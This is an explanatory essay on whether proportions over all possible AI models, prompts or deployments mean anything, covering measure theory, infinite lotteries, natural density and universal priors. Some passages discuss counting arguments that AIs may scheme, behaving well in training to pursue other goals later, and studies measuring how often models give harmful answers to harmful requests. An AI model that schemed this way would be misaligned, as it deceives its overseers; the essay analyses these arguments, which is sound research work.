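# Do fractions of all possible AI models, prompts or deployments mean anything?

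## What a claim about a fraction of possible systems says

Arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on claims about proportions, such as that most possible goals would be dangerous in a powerful AI, that almost no possible AI systems share human values, or that a chatbot gives harmful answers to only a tiny share of requests. Some of these are ordinary statistics, like "12% of the houses in this town have a cellar." Others concern a collection that is infinite or too large to survey, so it is unclear how to compute the fraction. Mathematicians and philosophers worked on this problem long before computers existed, in puzzles about infinite lotteries, random lines in circles and the sizes of sets.

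The collections at issue are mostly of models, prompts or deployments. A *model* is a trained or trainable AI system. A *prompt* is a finite string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model receives as input. A *deployment* is one occasion on which somebody puts a model to use, with the inputs, tools and surroundings of that occasion. Here is one claim about each:

- A commenter under the forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* imagines a gigantic neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights, and considers every possible way of filling in those weights. Some settings would presumably give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Of these, the commenter writes, only a "vanishingly small" fraction would be friendly.
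- Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with safety training. They took one answer to each, built from the likeliest token at every step. The model answered harmfully to 1.6% of the requests.
- In a footnote Angell and colleagues imagine a service that handles a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output. On average the service produces at least one harmful output a day.

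Each claim has a set, a property that members of the set have or lack, and a way of weighting the members. All three are explicit for the 313 requests. The set is the list of requests, the property is that the most-likely-token answer is harmful, and every request counts equally. In the footnote, the set is a day's queries with their possible outputs, the property is harmfulness, and the weights are the model's output probabilities. The commenter specifies a set (the settings of a model's weights that give a superintelligence) and a property (friendliness) but leaves the weighting to the reader, who will probably assume that each setting counts equally.

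A small change to one part of the claim can change the fraction a lot. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request and checked whether at least one was harmful, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. The model, the requests and their equal weighting stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but rose to 63.9%, so the two models tied on the first property and differed by about 10 percentage points on the second.

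The footnote contains a slip of this kind, because it equates an average of one harmful output a day with a certainty of at least one. If the day's million queries are independent and each has a probability of exactly one in a million of producing a harmful output, some days will have none and others two or three. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

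The set of queries matters as well. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests, even if the model hasn't changed. They assign each query an "elicitation probability", the probability that it produces the behaviour in question, instead of classifying it as either producing the behaviour or not.

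One counterexample refutes a claim about every member of a set, and one example proves a claim about some member, so neither claim requires deciding how much weight each member gets. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supposes that a designer of minds faces at least a billion binary choices, which gives at least 2^1,000,000,000 distinct designs. A claim that every design has some property then has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one design has the property has that many chances to be true. A claim about most designs does require weights, and Arbital says only that the size of the space does not stop anyone from thinking about what most designs are like.

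### The vocabulary of measure

The standard vocabulary comes from Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms for probability. The *sample space* is the set of all outcomes under consideration. For one throw of a die, it is the numbers 1 to 6. An *event* is a set of outcomes to which the theory assigns a size. For example, throwing an even number is the event {2, 4, 6}.

A *measure* is the rule that assigns the sizes. No size is negative, the empty set has size 0, and the sizes of non-overlapping sets add up, even over an endless sequence of such sets. Length is a measure on the number line, so the interval from 2 to 5 has size 3. A *probability measure* is a measure that gives the whole sample space size 1. The usual example is a fair die, with 1/6 on each face. A loaded die with 1/2 on the six and 1/10 on each other face also satisfies the axioms, which don't favour either die. The probability of an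 even number is 1/2 for the fair die and 7/10 for the loaded one.

A *null set* is a set of measure zero, and it need not be empty. If the measure is length, the single point 0.5 is a null set in the interval from 0 to 1. If a process picks a point from that interval, and the probability that the point falls in any part of the interval equals that part's length, then each point has probability zero, but the process always picks one.

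A set is *countable* if its members can be put in a list, possibly endless, where each has a definite place. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are countable, but the real numbers between 0 and 1 are *uncountable*, meaning that no such list can contain them all. Given any list of these numbers written as infinite decimals, we can construct a new decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. We use only the digits 4 and 5 to avoid trouble with numbers that have two decimal forms. The new number differs from every entry, so the list was incomplete.

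Given a measure μ, the fraction of a sample space Ω that has property A is μ(A)/μ(Ω), provided that μ(Ω) is neither zero nor infinite. If μ counts members, the fraction of a die's faces that are even is 3/6. For the fraction of whole numbers that are even, the same μ gives infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

### Cardinality and proportion

Comparing the sizes of the two infinite sets directly does not help. Two sets have the same *cardinality* when their members can be paired off with none left over on either side. Pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and in general n with 2n matches every whole number with exactly one even number and leaves no even number out. The two sets therefore have the same cardinality, even though it seems there should be half as many even numbers. Galileo's version of the puzzle used the square numbers, and Mancosu uses it as the running example in *Measuring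 the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*, a history of attempts to compare infinite collections.

The multiples of a million can be paired one-to-one with the whole numbers, and so can the numbers that are not multiples of a million, so cardinality cannot distinguish "one in a million" from "all but one in a million". The same problem arises with prompts. Suppose a model answers some prompt harmfully and still does so however much padding a user adds to the end. If prompts can be any length, the model fails on infinitely many of them, as many as there are prompts in total. This is true whether the model fails on nearly every request or has only one obscure flaw.

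A fraction depends on the choice of probability measure even when the sets being compared differ in cardinality. There are uncountably many real numbers between 0 and 1, but only countably many of them are ratios of whole numbers, such as 1/2 or 3/7. Measured by length, the ratios together have size 0. But tossing a coin and writing down 1/3 for heads and 1/2 for tails also defines a probability measure on that interval, and under it the ratios have probability 1.

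Some sets can also be compared by inclusion, the idea that a part is smaller than the whole. Norton shows in *Paradox* that inclusion cannot compare the odd numbers with the even numbers, because neither set contains the other. Where inclusion does apply, it shows which set is larger but not by what ratio.

### What kind of set each case is

How serious this is depends on how we describe the systems, because "possible models" can refer to very different kinds of sets.

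| Members of the set | Kind of set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models as weights at fixed precision | Finite | n weights of b bits each allow 2^(bn) settings |
| Models as real-valued weights | Uncountable | A single weight already ranges over a continuum |
| Models as programs | Countably infinite | Each program is a finite string, so one can list them by length and then alphabetically |
| Models as input-output functions | Finite, or uncountable if inputs may be of any length | N inputs and k outputs allow k^N functions; with endlessly many inputs and at least two outputs, no list is complete |
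| Prompts under a context limit | Finite | There are finitely many tokens and finitely many places |
| Prompts without a limit | Countably infinite | Each prompt is still a finite string |
| Actual deployments | Finite | People will use any given model a finite number of times |
| Possible deployments | Open-ended | Nobody has a list of all the users, tools and surroundings that could occur |

Computers store weights at finite precision, so the first row describes real models most literally. A network with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each has 2^128,000,000,000 possible settings, a finite number with about 38.5 billion digits. Researchers often treat weights as real numbers anyway because the mathematics is easier. But finitely many points have no volume, so all the settings that a computer can store form a null set in the space of real-valued weights. "Almost all" settings usually means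 all those outside some null set, so a theorem about them need not on its own apply to any model that anyone has run.

### Defined and relevant

A finite set always has a *uniform distribution*, a probability measure that gives every member the same weight, but no probability measure does this on a countably infinite set. We can therefore give meaning to "a fraction of all prompts" by fixing a vocabulary and a context limit, the most tokens a model accepts at once, which makes the set of possible prompts finite. This answers the worry about infinity for every existing model.

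With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per prompt, there are 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4699, prompts of full length. All shorter prompts together add only about one part in 50,000, so under the uniform distribution nearly all the probability is on prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. Nearly all of those are gibberish. Even on the generous assumption that 1,000 of the 50,000 tokens would continue the text sensibly at each point, only 10^3000 full-length prompts are sensible, or one in 10^1699.

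In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges makes a similar point about a published argument that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. That argument starts from roughly 10^270 possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation. Gyges replies that almost all of these are nonsense that an algorithm would hardly ever output.

The uniform fraction also reflects almost nothing a user would care about. At ten billion prompts a day, people would send fewer than 4 × 10^14 prompts in a century. A model could fail on every one of them and still have a uniform failure rate below one in 10^4684. Another model could produce garbage on almost every string of tokens and still respond well to every prompt its users send. If a developer doubled the context limit to 2,000 tokens, the prompts that fit the old limit would make up only about one part in 10^4699 of the new total, although people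 would presumably keep typing much the same things.

Even when the number of possible models is finite, the fraction with some property depends on what you count. Consider a toy model with two weights, each either 0 or 1, that multiplies its input by both. When both weights are 1, the model copies its input, and the other three settings always return 0. The four settings therefore produce only two functions, so the fraction of models that copy is exactly a quarter if you count settings and exactly half if you count functions.

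A fraction is defined once somebody has fixed a set, a property and a measure that together yield a number. Whether it is the right fraction for a given conclusion is a separate question. The 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B is defined, and it is a reasonable figure for comparing how models handle plainly harmful requests. It is a poor figure for the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong, because all 313 requests were harmful. A fraction can also be relevant but undefined. A regulator might well want to know the share of possible future deployments that end in serious harm, but that share has no value until someone specifies the set and the weights.

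### Indifference and counting arguments

When nobody has said how to weigh the possibilities, the traditional remedy is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to favour any of them. Pierre-Simon Laplace relied on it in the early nineteenth century when he defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all equally possible cases. By this definition, the probability of drawing the ace of spades from a well-shuffled deck is 1/52. The principle concerns what someone should believe given what they know, and it applies even where no physical process makes the possibilities occur equally often.

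A *counting argument* infers that an X is more likely than a Y because there are more possible Xs than Ys. The version in *counting arguments in ai safety* is that if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X, unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The post's example is a superintelligent AI whose goals fall somewhere in a vast space of possible goals, only a "tiny corner" of which is compatible with human survival.

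Gyges describes a three-step version used in arguments against evolution. Its proponents count the possible states of something, such as a protein, argue that only a minute fraction of them function, and conclude that finding a functional one at random is practically impossible. This version explicitly assumes a random draw. The two-line form replaces that assumption with the clause about having no strong reason to expect a Y, which relies on the principle of indifference.

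Some narrower arguments about training take the same form. One is the argument for expecting AIs to scheme (behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later), which Belrose and Pope dispute in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Such arguments often count the possibilities without weighting them. For example, the website If Anyone Builds It asks why an AI would pursue anything other than what its developers trained it to pursue, and answers that "there are many ways to perform well in training" (*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*). An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might care about red barns, or about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. The answer lists these motives without saying how much weight each should get.

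## Equal chances for every string or program

A claim about "most" programs, or "most" prompts of any length, would be easiest to interpret if every member of the set had the same chance. Kolmogorov's axioms rule this out for countably infinite sets like these. For a sample space Ω and a function P that assigns a real number to each event, the axioms are:

1. No probability is negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
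2. The whole space has probability 1: P(Ω) = 1.
3. Finite additivity: if A and B do not overlap, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
4. Countable additivity: if no two of the events A1, A2, A3, … overlap, then P(A1 or A2 or A3 or …) = P(A1) + P(A2) + P(A3) + …

The fourth axiom implies the third. *Uniform probability in cosmology* (Wenmackers, 2023) states both axioms because a finite sample space needs only the first three, and because one of the rival theories it discusses drops the fourth.

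### The infinite fair lottery

Suppose a lottery has one ticket for each whole number, and every ticket has the same probability p of winning.

- If p is negative, it violates axiom 1.
- If p is positive, finitely many tickets already cause trouble. With p at one in a million, the first two million tickets would together have probability 2. In general, any N larger than 1/p gives Np > 1, which is more than the whole space has.
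- If p is zero, axiom 4 makes P(Ω) equal to 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, but axiom 2 makes it 1.

So p cannot be any real number. The proof also covers prompts and programs, since we can number them and treat them as tickets. Only the case p = 0 uses countable additivity, so anyone who wants to keep the lottery must either give each ticket probability zero and drop axiom 4, or use probabilities that are not real numbers.

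Unequal chances avoid this problem. Giving the tickets probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfies all four axioms. But under any countably additive probability, the tickets' individual probabilities sum to 1, so some finite stretch at the start of the list holds at least 99% of the total, leaving at most 1% for the infinitely many later tickets. Likewise, any such probability on prompts has a length beyond which all longer prompts together have very little probability. Wenmackers mentions an odd consequence that Kevin Kelly drew from this, that if a universal claim is false, we should expect to meet a counterexample sooner rather than later. Someone who doubts that a model answers every prompt safely would have to be nearly certain, before any testing, that the first failure comes before some particular place in the list.

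Wenmackers describes two reactions to the paradox. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, the cosmologist Alan Guth and the philosopher John Norton conclude that a fair lottery on a countably infinite set has no meaning in terms of probability. Jaynes held that an infinite set makes sense in probability theory only as the limit of a specified sequence of finite sets. The probability that a whole number is even can then be anything between 0 and 1, depending on the sequence (one choice gives natural density, the subject of the next section). Norton requires a fair lottery to stay the same however one renumbers the tickets. He therefore gives the same chance, "as likely as not", to every infinite set of tickets that leaves infinitely many out, including both the even numbers and the multiples of a million.

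The other reaction is to call the axioms too narrow. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti gave up countable additivity, while Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Wenmackers allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. Wenmackers concludes that the lottery is contradictory only in combination with Kolmogorov's axioms. She also notes that Kolmogorov called his restriction to countably additive models arbitrary but defended it as useful.

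This seems right as a point of logic, but it does little to support a claim like "one prompt in a million gets a harmful answer". Even if we accept the lottery, equal chances for single prompts do not alone determine the chance of an infinite set of prompts.

### Tossing a coin forever

Infinite sequences of bits are uncountable, like infinite decimals, but they are easier to handle than finite strings because flipping a fair coin for each bit defines a uniform measure on them.

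*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) starts its construction with *cylinders*. A cylinder is the set of all infinite binary sequences that share a given beginning, such as 101. If each bit is a fair coin toss, a beginning of n bits has probability 2^-n, so the cylinder for 101 has probability 1/8. These probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, the cylinder for 101 splits into the cylinders for 1010 and 1011, which each have probability 1/16. Carathéodory's extension theorem then extends the assignment uniquely to a countably additive measure on all sets that can be built from cylinders by complements and countable unions.

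Any single sequence lies inside a cylinder of probability 2^-n for every n, so its probability must be zero. Zero probability for every outcome led to a contradiction in the lottery, but it doesn't here, because axiom 4 applies only to sums over countably many events and no list contains all the infinite sequences.

People sometimes speak of "indifference over infinite bitstrings", for instance in the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's dispute with Belrose and Pope over counting arguments. Tossing a fair coin for each bit gives every infinite bitstring the same probability, zero, but so does tossing a bent coin that lands heads two times in three. The fair coin's measure is uniform because it gives all beginnings of the same length the same probability. The phrase should therefore refer to indifference about each next bit. If the bits encode programs, this does not amount to indifference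 between programs.

The coin-toss measure is also useless for learning when the bits represent observations. After a thousand zeros, it still gives the next bit an even chance of being a one. Programs can generate patterned sequences such as all zeros or the binary digits of pi, but there are only countably many programs, so the measure assigns probability zero to the set of all sequences that programs can generate. To learn from patterns, we need a measure that gives patterned sequences more weight.

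### Weights that shrink with length

Programs are usually weighted by length, but simply giving every n-bit string a weight of 2^-n fails because the total is infinite. The two one-bit strings have a combined weight of 1, as do the four two-bit strings, and so on for every length.

The fix is to require programs to be *self-delimiting*, which means that the machine can tell where a program ends without an end marker. No program may then be the beginning of another. The four strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition. If the machine reads fair coin tosses until it has a complete program, it gets 0 with probability 1/2, 10 with probability 1/4, and 110 and 111 with probability 1/8 each, which add up to 1. A program of n bits has probability 2^-n because n tosses have to come out a particular way. No sequence of tosses can begin with two different programs, so the sum can never exceed 1,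 a fact called Kraft's inequality. The sum can fall short of 1 if some sequences of tosses never complete a program.

We can also get these weights by counting. Among strings of 1,000 bits, 1,024 times as many begin with a given 10-bit program as with a given 20-bit program, because the shorter program leaves ten more bits free. The machine ignores whatever follows the program, so all strings that begin with the same program make it do the same thing. Giving every long string equal weight therefore gives shorter programs more weight.

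How unequal the weighting is depends on the code. Swapping the names 0 and 111 in the four programs above would cut one program's weight from 1/2 to 1/8 without changing what it does.

### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to base prediction on weights of this kind. His scheme uses a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. A *prior* is the probability assignment with which someone starts before seeing any data. In Neth's version, the machine U reads bits from one tape and writes bits to another, and it cannot erase what it has written. The universal prior of a string b is

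λ_U(b) = the sum of 2^-ℓ(ρ) over all minimal programs ρ that make U's output begin with b,

where ℓ(ρ) is the length of ρ in bits and "minimal" means that no shorter beginning of ρ would have sufficed. Roughly, this is the probability that U prints b first when it reads fair coin tosses. A string gets more weight if a short program prints it, and also if many programs do. To predict the next bit after x, one divides λ_U(x1) by λ_U(x).

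The result is not quite a probability measure. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, so the weights of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the weight of x. Neth describes a way to rescale the weights. A bigger practical difficulty is that no algorithm can compute the prior exactly.

Since there are infinitely many universal machines, there are also infinitely many universal priors. The standard reassurance is the *invariance theorem*, which limits how much these priors can differ. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) defines a machine U as universal if for every machine V there is a string v such that U, given v followed by x, does what V does with x. The string v acts as an interpreter, so if it has c bits, any program for V becomes a program for U that is c bits longer. A string's *Kolmogorov complexity*,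 the length of the shortest program that prints it, therefore rises by at most c when we move from V to U, however long the string is. For the same reason, the string's weight falls by at most a factor of 2^c. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the general bound that a string's universal prior is at least 2^-ℓ times the probability that a machine T prints it on random input, where ℓ is the length of T's description.

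If both machines are universal, the bound holds in both directions, with a different constant each way. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), this is why researchers in the field have treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant. They prove theorems that hold for every universal machine.

A constant can be large, though. A 100-bit interpreter is shorter than 13 characters of ordinary text, but it allows the weights to differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that for any two fixed machines, the complexities per bit converge as the sequence gets longer. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything", and so can the ratio of the probabilities.

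Because of the theorem, some results about prediction still hold when the machine changes. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on data from one machine's prior and tested on data from another's. The guarantee on its average error keeps the same form, but the term for imperfect training grows by a factor of up to 4^c, which is more than a million for c = 10.

### A rigged machine

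It is easy to build a universal machine that is extremely biased towards any chosen program. The machine reads the first k bits of its input. If they are all 1, it runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest. Otherwise, it ignores the rest and runs the chosen program.

The new machine is still universal, because it can do anything U can do once it has read k ones. But k fair tosses all come out 1 with probability only 2^-k. For k = 10 this is 1/1,024, so the favoured program has at least 1,023/1,024 of the weight, or just over 99.9%. All other programs share the rest. The invariance theorem still holds, because each string keeps at least 1/1,024 of the weight it had under U.

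If at least one program has a property and at least one lacks it, then whether most programs, weighted by a universal prior, have the property depends on the universal machine used to define the prior. One machine gives over 99.9% of the weight to programs with the property, and another gives over 99.9% to programs without it. This holds whether the property is friendliness, scheming or printing only zeros.

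Data can sometimes undo the bias. If the favoured program gets one bit of the observed sequence wrong, it drops out, and the remaining weights are in the same proportions as under U. But suppose the favoured program prints ten zeros and then only ones, and the first ten observed bits are zeros. The rigged prior then gives more than 99.9% probability to a one as the eleventh bit, where an ordinary machine would presumably favour another zero. Neth calls machines with this sort of preference "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green if already observed and otherwise blue.

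The problem gets worse when the prior guides action, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under a universal prior over computable environments. They prove that mixing any computable environment into a universal prior, with almost any share of the weight, produces another universal prior. In one of their examples, a single environment gets a weight of 0.999 and the original prior gets 0.001.

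Their "dogmatic prior" uses this result to make AIXI follow any computable policy, however bad. It puts half its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An obedient agent never sees evidence against this environment, because its observations are the same as under the original prior. The agent deviates only if it expects almost no reward from obeying.

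They also construct an "indifference prior" for an AIXI that maximizes reward over only its first m steps. As with the ordinary prior, the machine's input bits are fair coin tosses. The machine reads m of these bits and uses them to flip or keep each of the agent's m yes-or-no actions before the environment responds. The agent's observations therefore don't depend on its choices, so every policy is optimal.

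Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that, for a suitable choice of the machine that defines the prior, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. An average over "all possible environments" therefore depends on the machine as much as a fraction of all possible programs does.

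### The search for a natural machine

Ruling out rigged machines requires a way to tell which machines are natural. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, concede that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it complexity 1. They regard this as a "philosophical nuisance", since the designer would have to know the string beforehand and build it into the machine. They suggest that a machine is natural if somebody can write a short interpreter for it on an agreed reference machine. But they admit that no agreed reference machine exists, and that picking the most natural one would be circular.

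The test also works better against some kinds of rigging than others. An interpreter for a machine with a million random digits built in has to contain those digits, so it is long. But if the favoured program is short, the interpreter is short too. Leike and Hutter's bound for the dogmatic machine depends on the complexity of the enforced policy, and "do nothing" is one of the simplest policies.

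Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he let universal machines simulate one another, with probabilities that depend on the lengths of the interpreters, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over the machines themselves and finds that including all universal machines yields the same class of priors as before. Averaging over machines therefore doesn't single out one prior, and we still have to choose the weights for the average.

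People could also choose the machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would converge on because they expect others to do so. With a well-chosen machine, the hidden constants in the paper's theorems stay small, and the exact choice matters little. This is a sensible way to make results comparable, but it gives no reason to think that the agreed weights match how often any real process produces a given program.

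The fairness of the coin can't supply the missing objectivity either. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that we get the same class of universal priors, taken over all suitable machines, if we replace the fair coin with another computable source of random bits, such as a biased coin. The source only has to give each individual infinite sequence probability zero. So a universal prior need not rest on the principle of indifference, even though Solomonoff's presentation can suggest that it does.

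Defenders can still appeal to the long run, because the rescaled universal priors agree on which sets have probability zero, so their predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. Neth accepts this but points out that it does not help after any particular finite number of observations. He adds that the exact priors converge but nobody can compute them, so anyone who wants to use one has to settle for a computable approximation. Every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some sequence that a program can generate by printing, at each step, the bit that the measure does not favour. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will ever agree.

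Sterkenburg goes further and argues that, for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits on computation that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. Much like the rigged machine, the chosen machine runs only that method within those limits. He therefore doubts that it means much to call a neural network's preference for simple functions an approximation to "the" universal prior, and recommends finding out what bias that particular network has and which data it suits.

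## Limiting frequencies and densities

Number theorists have a standard method for showing that half of the whole numbers are even. They calculate the share of even numbers up to some number n and take the limit as n grows. This defines a share for the even numbers without first assigning a probability to each number, so it avoids the problem of the infinite lottery. People who speak of "most programs" or "almost all prompts" may well have the same procedure in mind, though they seldom say in which order they would count.

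### Natural density

The *natural density* of a set A of whole numbers is

d(A) = the limit of #(A ∩ {1, 2, …, n})/n as n grows without bound,

where # counts members, provided the limit exists. The share of even numbers up to n is never more than 1/(2n) away from 1/2, so their density is 1/2. The multiples of a million have density 0.000001 and the remaining numbers 0.999999, so density separates two sets that cardinality could not. There are 10 squares up to 100 but only 1,000 up to a million, and their density is 0, although there are infinitely many of them. Any finite set has density 0, and any set that leaves out only finitely many numbers has density 1.

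Sometimes the share never approaches a single limit. Numbers with an odd number of digits make up all of the positive whole numbers up to 9, 1/11 of those up to 99, about 0.91 of those up to 999, and 1/11 again of those up to 9,999. These swings continue forever. The *upper density* of a set is the largest value that the share keeps coming arbitrarily close to, and the *lower density* is the smallest. Here they are 10/11 and 1/11. A set has a natural density exactly when its upper and lower densities are equal.

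### The order of the list

Density depends on the order in which one counts. Suppose we list the whole numbers as two odds, one even, two odds, one even:

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers among the first n entries now tends to 1/3. The share tends to 1/10 if nine odd numbers come before each even number, and to 0 if the even numbers go only into places 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

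Jaynes made this point when he remarked that the probability of an even integer can have any value between 0 and 1. Wenmackers quotes his comparison with a conditionally convergent series, an infinite sum whose total depends on the order of its terms. For example, the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … can be made to approach any number by taking more of the positive terms, or more of the negative ones, early on.

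A finite set has density 0 however the full list is ordered, and a set that leaves out only finitely many members of the list always has density 1. Reordering the list can give any other set any density from 0 to 1, or no density at all. So if a model answers infinitely many prompts harmfully and infinitely many safely, its failure rate is 1% under one ordering of all prompts and 99% under another.

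Whole numbers have an obvious order, but prompts and programs can be ordered in several ways that look about equally natural. Even for whole numbers, Wenmackers grants that counting by size may be uniquely well motivated because it is so simple, but she insists that it still involves choosing both an order and the points at which to stop and calculate the fraction.

### Prompts with an even number of tokens

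Even the most obvious order for prompts causes problems. It lists all strings over a vocabulary of V tokens by length, starting with the empty string, and alphabetically within each length. There are V^k strings of length k, roughly V − 1 times as many as all shorter strings together. Once all the strings of a given length have been listed, they therefore largely determine any fraction calculated over the list so far.

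Now consider the share of strings with an even number of tokens. Suppose the list has just completed length L.

- If L is odd, we can pair length 0 with length 1, length 2 with length 3, and so on up to L. The odd length in each pair has V times as many strings as the even one, so the even-length share is exactly 1/(V + 1).
- If L is even, the share is (V^(L+2) − 1)/((V + 1)(V^(L+1) − 1)), which tends to V/(V + 1) as L grows.

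Between these points, the share rises as prompts of each even length are counted and falls as prompts of each odd length are counted. For V = 50,000 it keeps swinging between about 0.00002 and 0.99998, so the set has no density. If a developer raised a context limit from 1,000 to 1,001 tokens, the share of possible prompts with an even number of tokens would fall from 99.998% to 0.002%.

Computer scientists who study sets of strings often calculate the share separately for each length instead, as Sin'ya (2020) does in *Asymptotic Approximation by Regular Languages*. The even-length share is then 1 at even lengths and 0 at odd ones, so it still has no limit, but its average over all lengths up to n tends to 1/2. *Sequential densities of rational languages* (2026) works the same example with letters that may have unequal probabilities. The probabilities make no difference, because strings of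 the same length are either all in the set or all outside it.

Averaging over lengths gives many sets a limiting density. Sin'ya cites a theorem that every *regular* set of strings, one that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, has a density in this averaged sense. For example, if a model always gives the same answer to the same input and reads only the last 1,000 tokens of a longer prompt, the prompts on which it fails form a regular set. Counting all prompts of a given length equally, the model fails on the same share at every length from 1,000 tokens up. The limit therefore exists and equals that share, but nearly all the strings counted are gibberish.

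The alphabetical order within each length can matter too. Strings that begin with the alphabetically first token make up 1/V of the strings of any given length, but they all come at the start of that length. They are about as numerous as all the shorter strings together, so their share of the list so far jumps to about one half once they have been listed. It then falls back towards 1/V as the other strings of that length are added.

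A small change in how a flaw works can also change its density enormously. Suppose a certain 20-token phrase makes a model answer harmfully, but only at the start of a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about one in 10^94 strings of any given length from 20 tokens up begins with the phrase. If the phrase instead works wherever it appears, the model fails on a set of density 1, because the strings that avoid a given phrase have density 0, a result that Sin'ya calls the infinite monkey theorem. But a random string would have to be around 10^94 tokens long before it was likely to contain the phrase, and no prompt that anyone sends will come near that length.

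| Property of the prompt (V = 50,000) | Share along the full list | Share at each exact length | Average over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of tokens | Swings between 0.00002 and 0.99998 | Alternates between 1 and 0 | Tends to 1/2 |
| Begins with the alphabetically first token | Swings between 0.00002 and about 1/2 | 0.00002 | Tends to 0.00002 |
| Contains a given 20-token phrase | Tends to 1 | Tends to 1 | Tends to 1 |

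### Where density differs from probability

Suppose we settle on one order. Density still falls short of a probability measure, in two ways that Wenmackers points out.

The first concerns combinations of sets. An *algebra* is a family of sets that contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any two of them, and therefore also their intersection. Kolmogorov's events form an algebra, but the sets with a natural density do not. Let A be the even numbers. Let B contain the even numbers with an odd number of digits and the odd numbers with an even number of digits. Both have density 1/2, since B takes every second number except where the number of digits changes. Their intersection is the even numbers with an odd number of digits. Its share of the numbers up to n keeps swinging between about 1/22 and 5/11 as n grows, so it has no natural density.

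*Density of group languages in shift spaces* (2024) gives a similar pair of sets of strings. Each set has a density, but the share of strings in both approaches 1/3 along some sequences of lengths and 1/6 along others, even after averaging. *Density of rational languages under shift invariant measures* (2025) shows that this cannot happen when both sets are regular. Without a restriction like this, the share of prompts in English and the share with harmful answers might both exist while the share of prompts that are in English and have harmful answers does not.

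Second, density breaks the fourth axiom, countable additivity. Each whole number has density 0, but the set of all whole numbers has density 1, so density fails in the same way as a fair infinite lottery with p = 0. Density is finitely additive where it exists. Mathematicians can extend it to all sets of whole numbers in more than one way, but every extension is still only finitely additive.

Every finite set of prompts has density 0, including the set of all prompts that people have ever typed or ever will. A countably additive probability would instead put nearly all its weight on some finite stretch of the list.

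### How much of a language a generator covers

Researchers in the theory of text generation use density with an order that has a stated meaning. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a game in which an adversary secretly picks a *language*, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a countable list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, a generator must output a string of the language that the adversary has not yet revealed. The generator succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one generator can succeed for every countable list.

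A generator can succeed at this and still produce very little of the language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator for English that outputs only "this generator is good", "this generator is very good" and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can become similarly narrow, because it avoids mistakes by retreating to ever smaller candidate languages.

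Kleinberg and Wei (2025) measure this in *Density Measures for Language Generation* by listing the strings of the target language and taking the share of the first N that the generator ever outputs. They use both upper and lower density, because a set that alternates between long full stretches and long empty ones can have an upper density close to 1 and a lower density close to 0. They construct a generator whose output has a lower density of at least 1/8 for any target language and any order in which the adversary reveals its strings.

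No such guarantee can exceed 1/2. If the adversary always reveals the first string on the list that neither side has produced, it gets to at least half of the first N strings before the generator does. A second paper by Kleinberg and Wei (2025), *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, raises the guarantee from 1/8 to this optimal 1/2. It also lets the adversary reveal only part of the language. If that part has lower density α, the generator still reaches α/2.

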